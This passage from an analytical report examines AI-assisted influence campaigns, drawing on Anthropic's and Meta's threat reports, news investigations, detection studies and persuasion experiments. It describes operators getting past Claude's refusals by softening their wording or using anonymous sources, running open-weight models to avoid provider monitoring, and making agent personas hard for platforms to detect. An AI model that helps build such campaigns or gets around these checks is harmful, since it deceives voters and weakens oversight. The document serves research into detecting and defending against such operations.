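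In the Malaysian case (GTG-84005), Claude's most important contribution was programming. The operators used it to build a system that targeted voters in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies, along with software for about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Anthropic links the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. The operators also used Claude to rewrite articles for a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. Anthropic says that Claude helped build and run the account network, but this does not show how many of the day-to-day decisions Claude made directly and how many were handled by code it had written.

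This platform's dashboards counted the likes and views that the fake accounts generated for each politician, and a customer could set a target. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Because the platform counted its own fake views, it could keep meeting its targets without reaching any voters. An agent connected to the dashboard would have a number to improve, but that number would not show whether the campaign was working.

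A Kenyan operator (GTG-54004) needed even less from the model. The operator supplied the message and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of 50 tweets that read like spontaneous comments by ordinary people. Some tweets praised the energy minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices. The operator used the same template to advertise shops.

### What long-term memory added

The agent in GTG-84006 had more freedom than most of the systems Anthropic describes. It ran on Claude inside a shared platform named Viktor, and Anthropic links its operators to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. The operators had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and told it in Persian that it was now that person. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not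 realise that AI was involved. Nobody can script live conversations, so the model must have chosen much of what to say.

It is harder to tell whether the agent also chose what to send. Anthropic calls the account "AI-assisted", which could mean that the agent sent its own replies or that a person approved each one first. The impersonation accounts once sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at the same time, and a person may well have ordered that.

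Each workspace in Viktor had its own memory files, which the operators filled with approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts, and updated over time. The agent took over much of the writers' work, and these files let it keep producing content without a person directing each session. People still reviewed the output, which passed from correctors to managers and needed a committee's approval.

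GTG-84002, an operation that Anthropic attributes with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, used memory more rigidly. Its single operator ran a Claude persona named Deadshot on a private platform. In hundreds of sessions, a master file gave the persona the same mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. For this mission, Claude wrote human rights reports for a front organisation, speeches for two people to deliver at the United Nations, and files on 18 members of the European Parliament. The operator also built a network of about 300 social media accounts to spread the message.

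The fishing museum's agent used its memory to learn, for example by noting the ramp at the side entrance. Deadshot's master file worked more like standing instructions. It kept the model on a plan that a person had made, and each session could continue the work even if the previous one had discovered nothing. An operator may want exactly this, but the file would also make an agent slow to notice that the plan was failing.

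Anthropic also noticed that when the doctrine, sources and style rules are all in shared files, the people who produce the content don't need to coordinate or even know each other. One operator was preparing a course to teach the workflow to others. A test of a single agent can't detect this kind of uplift, because the files make the people as well as the models interchangeable.

### More AI, but not clearly more agents

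Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, covers networks that the company removed from its platforms, mainly in the first half of the year. Every network it describes used generative AI in some form. One Russian network gave its invented people matching AI-generated photographs and videos, as well as biographies and research articles to make them look established. A year earlier, only some operators did this.

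A commercial operation based in Israel automated its commenting by connecting groups of fake accounts to an AI company's software interface. The accounts wrote large numbers of comments that suited the posts they appeared under, to make the network's main pages look popular. In the influence-for-hire business from 2025, Anthropic could see Claude deciding whether to react. The Israeli operation, as Meta describes it, could have worked without such decisions, because a program could have sent the model every new post on a list of pages and published whatever came back.

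Meta concludes that AI is becoming part of systems that can work "with minimal human intervention per unit of output". Low intervention per post is evidence of scale, but it is compatible with any degree of autonomy. For example, a person who spends an hour a day supervising ten comments can give each one six minutes. If the same hour covers 10,000 comments, each gets about a third of a second, but the person has as much control over the plan as before.

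Meta had not yet seen threat actors deploy agents that plan and adapt by themselves "extensively at scale", and it thought that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still prevented full automation.

People still seem to plan Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian campaign that Meta tracks. Its advertisements stopped in late January 2026 for more than a month. They resumed in March, targeting Hungary before an election there, and in late May returned to France and Germany but not to Israel, an earlier target. Someone clearly changed the plan more than once. Meta attributes the campaign to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company, and to ANO Dialog, an organisation with links to the Russian state. Both have staff who could have made these decisions, and Meta does not report that an agent made them.

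ANO Dialog could also measure its results better than any agent in the table. One of its networks ran opinion polls alongside its propaganda. In the United States, it promoted favourable articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, while surveying Americans on whether they viewed him positively. The polls may not have been very accurate, since many of the network's surveys used leading questions and some existed mainly to produce statistics for its advertisements. But an agent would still need something like them to find out whether it was changing minds.

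### The New York Times investigation

The strongest claim of autonomy in real campaigns comes from the New York Times, which reported on 18 September 2026 that operators in Iran, China and Israel had built agents on Chinese open-weight models and used them to run fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, *NYT*, US officials said it was one of the first times that agents on Chinese models had handled every stage of an online influence campaign. Another summary, The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), reports that the agents handled "nearly the entire process" and that the campaigns were relatively crude.

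The meaning of "every stage" depends on which stages one counts. The summaries mention opening accounts, filling them with posts about politics, and coordinating messages and interactions, but not measuring the response or changing the plan. The tasks they mention are the first three or four in most descriptions of a campaign, and an agent that did them all would be much more autonomous than the Bangladeshi script.

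The choice of model also affects what evidence is available. Anthropic and OpenAI can't see agents that run on other developers' open-weight models, so the scarcity of autonomous campaigns in their reports doesn't show that such campaigns are rare. A closed model's provider has records of what the model decided, but when a model runs on the operator's own machines, investigators have to infer its decisions from the accounts' behaviour, or learn about them from intelligence sources or the operators.

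IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, ran AI-controlled accounts that joined discussions about Israel's coming elections. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that it had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to autonomous agents running on DeepSeek. Only about 1,000 of the accounts were operational. The agents left comments to boost engagement, but Sellek said they were not very successful.

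This is the most direct statement of autonomy in any of the cases, though it comes from a company with an interest in how people see the project. IntelEye says it was doing defensive research into how others could misuse poorly protected models, and it denies running influence campaigns. The agents published comments both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, which is consistent with either an experiment or a business that sells engagement.

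IntelEye also differs from the general description in that it bought its accounts, whereas The Times describes agents that opened their own. Nine out of ten of the bought accounts were not operational. The supply of accounts, which was the weak point of the first premise, seems to have limited an operation that had plenty of agents.

The Israeli comment network that Meta reported and IntelEye's project both used AI to write comments that boosted engagement. They could be the same operation, but this similarity isn't enough to show it, because fake engagement is a common product and the Times traced two campaigns to private Israeli companies.

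The Iranian network is easier to compare across sources. According to the Times investigation, its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, posted popular memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and criticised the Republican Party. They had nearly 80,000 followers and were active in the first half of 2026. Meta's report, which covers mostly the same six months, describes an Iranian network of 35 accounts with about 79,400 followers.

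These are probably the same network. The country and period match, and two separate Iranian networks are unlikely to have almost exactly the same following. Meta counts only followers on its own platforms, so if the match is real, the Times figure presumably covers only those platforms or came from Meta. All of this is inferred from the numbers and unconfirmed.

If it is right, the two descriptions differ, because Meta mentions some AI-generated content but no agents. Meta may have seen the posts but not the software that produced them, while US intelligence agencies knew more. Or the agents may have done less than the phrase "every stage" suggests. The size of the network doesn't settle which, because three people could run 35 accounts by hand. But its small size does explain how Meta could remove an agent-run network and still say truthfully that it had not seen agents deployed extensively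 at scale.

IntelEye has said on the record that it gave agents control of accounts, US officials and researchers attribute the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to state-backed groups, and Meta removed an Iranian network that was at least very similar to the one in the Times. But the evidence doesn't establish how long any of these agents worked before a person intervened, or whether any of them changed its approach because of what it read, and the second premise depends on both.

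A separate analysis suggests that agents had not yet changed influence operations on X overall. *More sophistication, less slop*, by Two Six Technologies, a contractor that studies Russian and Chinese influence operations, found that each country had between 5,000 and 11,000 active inauthentic accounts throughout 2024–2026. The number of accounts didn't rise much, and their posting fell by half. Operators were reusing old accounts for new campaigns and were not widely using agents to create new accounts. The company thinks operators may lack the skills to do this, or X may be protected well enough to prevent it.

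The count includes only accounts that the company identified as inauthentic. Kyle Crichton, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Times that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user", and the count would miss any that succeeded. The fall in posting is also weak evidence against the presence of agents, because a good agent might post less often and time its posts more carefully. The analysis does make it unlikely that agents had already filled X with crude new accounts, but a smaller number of careful ones could easily have escaped notice.

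### Why the evidence from hacking is stronger

Autonomy is much better documented in cyber operations than in influence campaigns. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that carried out attacks autonomously. By September 2026 it had found criminals and a lone activist working in a similar way, with groups of agents that attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days. Another group had 13 agents collecting public information on a schedule without supervision. Part of the reason is that an agent breaking into a computer gets a clear result at almost every step, such as whether a password works, and can use it to choose the next step. The evidence is also easier to collect, because the agent acts through tools. The provider's records contain both the commands and the results, and the victim's system may hold a second record, whereas a change in somebody's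 opinion leaves no such record. People kept some decisions in the hacking cases too, especially choosing targets and reviewing what the agents had stolen, and a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. But these operators were willing to let agents work alone where feedback was quick and reliable, so the lack of similar evidence from influence campaigns probably has more to do with poor feedback and poor visibility than with reluctance to hand over control.

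## What model providers and platforms can stop

The fourth premise was that model providers and platforms do not stop an operation before it achieves its aim. The provider of a closed model can see a campaign being built, while a platform can see it once it is running.

### What the provider of a closed model can see

Someone who builds a campaign with a closed model has to explain much of it to the model. The instructions, source files and code all pass through the provider's computers. The provider can ban the account, train the model to refuse such requests, and write an automated detector for similar behaviour. It can also share indicators, which are traces such as domain names that other companies can search for.

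Anthropic's case of the 70 fake news sites shows how useful this view can be. To a reader, the sites looked like unrelated local newsrooms, but Anthropic could link them to a single customer, and it published a technical identifier that the sites shared. Anthropic says it disrupted the network early, before the sites had built a real audience, but the network had already run for at least eleven weeks. The sites were coordinating their publishing by 11 September 2025, and the report covers disruptions from December onwards.

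Refusals were easier to get around than bans. When Claude refused to help with parts of the Malaysian election platform, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the operator switched to anonymous sources.

A provider may not know who its customer is. Anthropic found influence operators hiding behind VPNs, foreign phone numbers, rotated accounts and intermediary services. In a hacking case it reported, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks, so their requests would have looked like a legitimate customer's. The content of requests can also look ordinary. Anthropic first identified the Central African operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

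After content is published, the provider mostly has to guess how much its model contributed to a campaign and how many people saw the results. Anthropic matched one item that Claude had written to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, but it could not tell how much of the Russian state outlets' total output had passed through Claude. It also couldn't verify the millions of views shown on the Malaysian operator's dashboard.

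### What open weights remove

An operator who runs an open-weight model on private hardware avoids the provider's controls, which is why the monitoring system in Mali survived the ban on its builder.

When operators use a local model, platforms also lose the information a model provider could have shared. Meta found the network behind the fake International Burke Institute after reviewing information from OpenAI, whose model the operators had used.

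Hardware still limits such an operator, but it restricts the quality of the model more than the number of posts. If forty personas each write ten 50-word posts a day, they need about 27,000 tokens of finished text, which a computer generating 30 tokens a second produces in 15 minutes. Reading threads and reasoning about them takes much longer, but one machine could plausibly manage it. A model with 14 billion parameters runs on a good gaming computer, while the largest open-weight models need a server with several data-centre chips, which the operator has to buy or rent. The operator also needs the skill to set up the model, connect it to the accounts and repair the system when a website changes.

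How much quality the operator gives up depends on the task. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the overall gap is less than a year. For linking accounts, the gap was small in all but the hard cases. There seems to be no published comparison for running a whole campaign, since Anthropic has reported scores on its campaign test only for Claude models.

If the gap is just under a year there too, the best open-weight models now perform roughly like Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. This is a rough guess, because the overall gap may not apply to every skill. But Opus 4.6 scored below Mythos Preview, which still needed substantial human direction, so an operator using an open-weight model probably still has to direct much of the work.

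### What a platform looks for

Platforms compare accounts with each other because a single fake account may look normal. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) lists similarity, timing, duplicated content and network structure among the usual signals of coordination. It also notes that not all coordination is manipulation, so platforms need to check each signal against innocent explanations.

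| Signal | What the platform compares | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared infrastructure | The internet connections, devices and phone numbers behind the accounts | A family shares one connection |
| Timing | When accounts register and post | Fans are watching the same match |
| Network structure | Who follows, shares and answers whom | The members of a club know each other |
| Account history | Sudden changes of name, subject or activity | A business has a new owner |
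| Text | Identical or very similar posts | People are copying out a petition |

A platform can learn little from the text of a single post about whether it belongs to an influence campaign. An angry resident could write "The mayor has had eight years to fix that bridge", and so could one of forty personas in a campaign. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would flag a pensioner who asked a chatbot to tidy up her complaint. For this reason, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) stresses that finding coordinated accounts requires analyzing the structure of their interactions as well as their text.

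Crude coordination is easy to find. On Moltbook, *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for duplicate posts, matching activity, numbered variants of a name and accounts that replied to themselves. Of 27,270 agents, 13.7% showed at least one of these signs. One message appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. Platforms can sometimes stop such accounts quickly, too. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of Moltbook's comments, and their share of activity fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened.

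### Meta's case for behavioural detection

In August 2026, Meta said that behavioural detection still works against influence operations that use AI. It said it identified the networks in its report through behaviour, technical indicators and network analysis, which are difficult to mask entirely, even with AI. One Russian network renamed a set of dormant pages at the same time, just before its campaign in Hungary. A network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria included accounts that posted identical stories in very quick succession. Meta also found an Iranian network aimed at Africa, even though it used proxies and clean devices to avoid leaving links between its accounts.

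The fourth premise is also about speed, and the evidence for it is mixed. Meta says its systems typically block Doppelganger's advertisements before anyone sees them, and it acted against the Hungarian campaign before the election. But a network run from France and Spain had pages with about 184,200 followers by the time Meta removed it. The Israeli comment network had about 248,000 followers on Instagram, although it produced fake engagement and may have supplied some of those followers itself.

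Meta acknowledges that disruption usually displaces operators without eliminating them. In its work on fraud, it found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell or use once they had aged. Operators who can create accounts in such numbers may be able to treat removal as an ordinary business cost. Meta also says its advantage over agents that plan and adapt is "likely not indefinite".

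### The operations that nobody reports

A platform's report on the networks it removed cannot show how many it missed. Suppose 30 crude networks and 10 careful ones are active, and the platform catches 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the careful ones. It removes 28 networks and can truthfully say that behavioural signals exposed all 28, while nine careful networks remain active. If the careful networks had never existed, it would have removed 27, and its report would look almost the same.

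Providers' reports and totals of removed material have the same problem. Reddit's AI tools remove nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026). That could mean that the defences are strong or that the supply of fake votes is enormous. In November, Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) cited an advertised price of two cents per upvote. This suggests that somebody still finds the votes worth selling, though it doesn't show that they escape removal.

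### Agents that look ordinary one by one

The opposing view is that a platform can't detect a good enough group of agents. Each persona can have its own voice, interests and active hours, so that no single account looks odd and no repeated phrase connects them. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) calls such manipulation fundamentally difficult to detect because agents resemble people, persist, adapt to context and can take on any character the operator chooses. Its experiments were simulations, so they don't show how well such agents would evade a real platform's investigators.

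In an essay that Stuff republished, the computer scientist Filippo Menczer describes fox8, a network of more than a thousand bots that his team found on Twitter in mid-2023. The bots promoted cryptocurrency scams and held realistic conversations with each other and with people. Neither Botometer, the team's own bot detector, nor models trained to recognise AI-written text could tell them from human accounts. The researchers caught them only because the operators had failed to filter out posts in which ChatGPT refused a request and described itself as an AI language model, and a model that never refuses would not produce such posts.

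Researchers can avoid depending on such luck by planting a campaign whose members they already know. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) did this in *TeleTwin* with data from Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. They collected about a million real messages from 195 channels covering the wars in Gaza and Iran, then added 5 to 20 invented channels. For each invented channel, an open-weight model wrote ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, plus one or four a day that pushed a fictional story. The campaigns existed only in the dataset, so no subscribers saw them.

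The researchers scored each detector by how often it ranked a campaign channel as more suspicious than an ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Searching for identical text worked perfectly until each channel phrased the story in its own words, which lowered its score to between 0.36 and 0.53. Searching for synchronised posts failed in the same way once the channels posted at different times. A detector that compared meanings scored 1.00 against every campaign with four story posts a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

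Quieter campaigns were harder to catch, even for that detector. With one story post a day and a vague rumour, it still ranked campaign channels above most ordinary ones, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign. In the hardest case, catching eight of ten campaign channels meant wrongly flagging 16.6% of the ordinary ones, or about 32. At that rate, a platform with 100,000 ordinary channels would wrongly flag 16,600.

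Those mistakes affected some groups more than others. In the hardest case, the detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some groups were small (only eight channels were Israeli), so Antonakaki and Ioannidis treat the rates as indicative. The channels at risk were mostly those that relay the same sources as their neighbours, as honest news aggregators also do.

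Antonakaki and Ioannidis then placed campaigns in a simulated Telegram where language models wrote every channel. The best detectors now scored only about 0.6, largely because the ordinary channels were about 40 times more similar to one another than real ones are. If people increasingly let AI write their posts, campaigns on real platforms may also become harder to detect.

Telegram's experience may be consistent with Meta's. The detectors in *TeleTwin* used only public messages, and the planted channels had no devices, phone numbers or internet connections that could expose them. A platform can see these for its own accounts, and giving each account a different voice doesn't hide them. Behavioural detection may therefore work well inside Meta while outside researchers, who see only the posts, miss the same kind of campaign.

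AI-written text may also leave more traces than the fox8 case suggests. In *TeleTwin*, a classifier using short runs of characters distinguished the simulated channels' posts from real ones with a score of 0.96. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that agents' posts became easier to detect over time, apparently because interacting with each other reinforced their style. This would make an operator's personas easier to detect if they spent months replying to one another.

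### Tests on live platforms

Few researchers have tested whether platforms block AI-run accounts, partly because a realistic test breaks the platforms' rules. In *Social Media Bot Policies*, Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024) tested eight platforms in the summer of 2024. They created the accounts by hand, then used a program to log in and post content generated by OpenAI's models. All eight platforms eventually let a post through and left it up. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts before a post succeeded, while X, Reddit, Mastodon and LinkedIn took no action.

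This was a very easy test to pass. For ethical reasons, the posts contained little more than the word "test", and the accounts never interacted with other users. A single account that posts once and interacts with nobody shows almost none of the behaviour that platforms look for. The results are also more than two years old. They do show that enforcement differed greatly between platforms, so a campaign that fails on Facebook might last on another platform.

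In a much longer test, from November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where people debate their opinions. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, they posted more than 1,700 comments, some in the voices of invented people such as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Reddit learned of the experiment only afterwards and banned the accounts, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports.

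heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* puts the number of accounts at 13. That works out at about one comment per account per day, much like the quiet campaigns in *TeleTwin*. Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, mentions dozens of accounts, so Reddit's filters may have removed some along the way without recognising the experiment. Willison also notes that people reviewed the comments before they went up. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about agents working alone, but good evidence that a small set of plausible accounts could take part in a busy, well-moderated forum for four months.

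### Whether users notice

Users might report fake accounts that a platform misses, but only if they recognise them. *Sleeper Social Bots* (Doshi, Novacic and colleagues, 2024) describes an early demonstration in which college students discussed an invented ballot measure on a private Mastodon server. Each discussion lasted 20 minutes and typically included five bots running on GPT-4 and five members of the research team. The bots' instructions contained five false claims about the measure, and the bots worked these into their replies. When someone argued that young children don't need social media, one bot answered that social media was "where i found my people".

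The students did not suspect the bots, and those who later tried to identify them were mostly wrong. Doshi and colleagues call the sample small and the findings preliminary. A 20-minute session also cannot test whether a "sleeper" can fit in for weeks before it acts, as it is supposed to.

A larger experiment supports the main finding. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into groups of three for a short online task, without telling them that some of their teammates were AI. Afterwards, participants labelled 32% of their AI teammates and 28% of their human teammates as AI. Knowing more about AI did not help them tell the two apart. They were suspicious of fast or scripted-sounding replies, but neither was a reliable clue.

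A statistical model did far better with the same conversations. In groups with one AI, it identified the AI 95% of the time, using features such as a more positive tone and fewer small grammatical words like "the" and "of". But it had learned from labelled examples of the same agents doing the same tasks. A platform has to recognise agents it has never seen, among millions of people, so 95% is more like an upper limit on its accuracy than a forecast of it.

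People may identify AI agents more easily by their behaviour than by their wording. In *SimSpark* (2025), participants struggled to tell simulated users from real ones, but found it easier when the designers removed the agents' social habits or their simulated daily lives.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is proof of personhood, a credential showing that a real person, ideally one with no other account, is behind a profile. According to Novaknown, Reddit asks for proof only when it already suspects a bot, which spares most users the trouble but does nothing about agents that arouse no suspicion. Checking everyone would be stricter but would make anonymity harder, as Radivojevic and colleagues acknowledge. A leaked list of verified identities could endanger Iranians whose security services already keep files on their social media accounts. A verified person can also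 hand an account to an agent, and the freelancers who unknowingly wrote for PeaceData would have passed any such check.

Fees have similar drawbacks. In October 2023, X began testing a $1 annual charge for new users in New Zealand and the Philippines. A thousand accounts would cost an operator $1,000 a year, which might put a spammer out of business, but an organisation with the Internet Research Agency's budget of $1.25 million a month could easily afford it. Radivojevic and colleagues point out that fees also keep out people in poorer communities.

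Platforms can restrict automated access by limiting or charging for the official interfaces that programs use. These restrictions would not have affected the bots in the 2024 test, which worked through an ordinary web browser, but they can affect honest services and researchers who use the official interfaces. X ended free academic access to its data in 2023, soon after Menczer's team had used it to look for bots like fox8.

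Menczer, in Stuff, calls for regulation that would give researchers access to platform data again. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to give vetted researchers some access. Independent researchers could check claims such as Meta's and look for networks that the platform missed. However, the data would include ordinary people's behaviour, and the most useful signals, such as devices and connections, are also the most private. Researchers can also make damaging mistakes. If they published a list of channels flagged by a detector like the one in *TeleTwin*, they could accuse far more honest channels than fake ones, mostly from a few political communities.

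Labels on automated accounts affect how people respond. For *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users small awards from either an apparently human account or an obvious bot. Recipients were significantly more likely to write back to the apparently human account. But covert operators won't label their accounts voluntarily, so the platform has to find an account before it can label it. California has banned some undisclosed bots since 2019, including those that mislead people to influence a vote, but Doshi and colleagues say it is unclear how the ban would be enforced.

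Menczer also proposes watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI-generated content) and limits on earning money from fake engagement. Someone with an open-weight model can leave the watermark out. Cutting off this income would hurt commercial operators such as the cryptocurrency scammers behind fox8, but not a government that funds its own campaigns.

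## From output to audience to changed opinion

The fifth premise is that an influence operation's output reaches people outside the operation and changes something they believe or do. This can fail even if the operation gets past every model provider and platform. Whether it holds depends on four quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
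| Output | Articles, posts and videos published | Perhaps nobody reads them |
| Reach | People who see them | Fake accounts add to the view count |
| Engagement | Likes, replies and shares | Opponents reply too |
| Effect | Changes in belief or behaviour | People might have changed their minds anyway |

Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. The 70 fake news sites that Anthropic traced to a French agency published at least 8,913 articles, but most of the content Anthropic identified drew little engagement from real people. A shocking post can attract thousands of replies from readers who think it is nonsense, so high engagement may not reflect any change in opinion. Someone may also change her mind after reading an article without ever clicking on anything.

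### A worked example

Suppose a campaign publishes 9,000 articles, about as many as those sites did. Each has 20 real readers, and 1% of them change their view. The number of people the campaign moves is

$$9{,}000 \times 20 \times 0.01 = 1{,}800$$

The 20 readers and the 1% are made-up examples. Whether 1,800 people matter depends on where they live. If they all lived in a town of 50,000, they could decide who becomes mayor. But the French agency published in about 20 languages, so the average would be 90 people per language.

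| Change to the example | People moved |
|---|---|
| None | 1,800 |
| Ten times as many articles, each with 20 readers | 18,000 |
| Ten times as many articles, sharing the original readers | 1,800 |
| One of the articles reaches a million readers | About 11,800 |
| Every article is three times as persuasive | 5,400 |

The example also assumes that nobody reads two of the articles. If the same 5,000 people did all the reading, each would read 36. The campaign would then persuade about 1,500 people if every article had an independent 1% chance of persuading each reader, but only 50 if just 1% of people can ever be persuaded. Experiments can't easily show which assumption is closer to the truth. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week, but concluded that detecting the combined effect of several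 would take an unrealistic number of participants.

AI mainly increases the number of articles. A writer producing five a day would need more than seven years of working days to write 9,000. AI may also make each article more persuasive, but one large experiment found it less than three times as persuasive as ordinary people even in live conversation, where it does best.

AI probably helps least with the number of readers per article, the factor with the most room to grow. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that audiences vary in size much more than messages vary in persuasiveness. A widely seen post may have a hundred times the audience of an ordinary one, but even a very persuasive message is seldom ten times as persuasive as an average one. In the example, getting a single article in front of a million people has more effect than tripling the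 persuasiveness of all 9,000 articles.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators can seldom measure a real campaign's effect, so they often rate how far it spread instead. Ben Nimmo developed the Breakout Scale for the Brookings Institution in 2020. It has six categories:

1. The content stays within one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms or spreads to several communities, but not both.
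3. It spreads to several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media carry it.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence.

Anthropic's September 2026 report rates eight of its nine influence cases.

| Operation | Category | Anthropic's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Radio station in the Central African Republic (GTG-04001) | 4 | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets |
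| Iranian propaganda institutions (GTG-34001) | 3 | Channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards shared the content |
| Fake news for Bangladesh (GTG-54006) | 3 | Matching videos on several channels and platforms |
| UAE-directed persona (GTG-84002) | 3 | Activity on several social media platforms |
| 70 fake news sites (GTG-54002) | 2 | No spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts |
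| Malaysian election platform (GTG-84005) | 2 | Several platforms, but no sign of real communities picking it up |
| Iranian exile opposition (GTG-84006) | 2 | The movement's own media and supporting accounts |
| Kenyan tweets (GTG-54004) | 1 | One platform, with no real people reached |
| Russian state media (GTG-24015) | Not rated | Established outlets published some of the material |

Most of the content drew little or no engagement from real people. Anthropic stopped several of the operations before they could build an audience, so the low ratings don't show how well those operations would have done if left alone.

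The operation in Category Four got its audience from daily broadcasts on Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group created in 2017, rather than from AI. Anthropic found that the material had the widest authentic reach where state media distributed it, which would include the Russian outlets that Anthropic left unrated.

Some of the Category Three ratings seem too high. Anthropic found the Bangladeshi operation's videos on several channels, but no evidence that they reached a wider audience. The rating therefore seems to depend more on where the videos appeared than on who watched them. A script can post to three platforms almost as easily as to one, so automation could raise an operation's rating without adding viewers.

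### What persuasion experiments have found

Researchers can measure persuasion directly by recruiting an audience. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked participants to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Some participants then discussed the proposal by text with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Other participants, the control group, chatted with an AI about something non-political.

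| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so a propagandist could make things up without losing much persuasiveness.

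Five to ten months later, the effect of AI persuasion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. If the effect faded similarly in the worked example, about 250 of the 1,800 people would still hold their changed opinion.

AI also changed people's behaviour in a further experiment, where participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence from their earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated.

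The benefit of having a profile of the target is less clear. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 received details such as the participant's age and politics, the odds that the participant agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher than with a human opponent. Without those details, GPT-4's advantage was not statistically significant. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a larger study, found only small effects from personalisation and attributed persuasion to factual content instead. The profiles that agents can now compile cheaply may therefore help an operator more in choosing whom to approach than in persuading them.

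In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied manipulation, which they define as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, Gemini 3 Pro pursued a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. The researchers told it to use manipulative techniques in one condition and gave it only the goal in another. A control group read information cards slanted towards one answer.

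The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but the size of the effect varied with the subject and the country, so results from Britain may not hold in India. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict whether it succeeded. Counting such techniques in a model's output is a poor substitute for testing the model on people.

The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit came closer to a real campaign because its subjects didn't know they were in a study. It took place in r/changemyview, where users can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view. The researchers' draft reported that AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. The researchers never got their subjects' consent, and they decided not to publish after protests. The result is also hard to generalise because people who start a discussion there have asked strangers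 to argue with them.

### From a willing participant to a passing reader

Someone scrolling past a post has not asked for a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this matters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a working chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

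That single conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the 0.034 from eight weeks of quiet persuasion. When the researchers treated one question as a yes-or-no vote, the single conversation moved 21% of votes, while the quiet persuasion moved about 1%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

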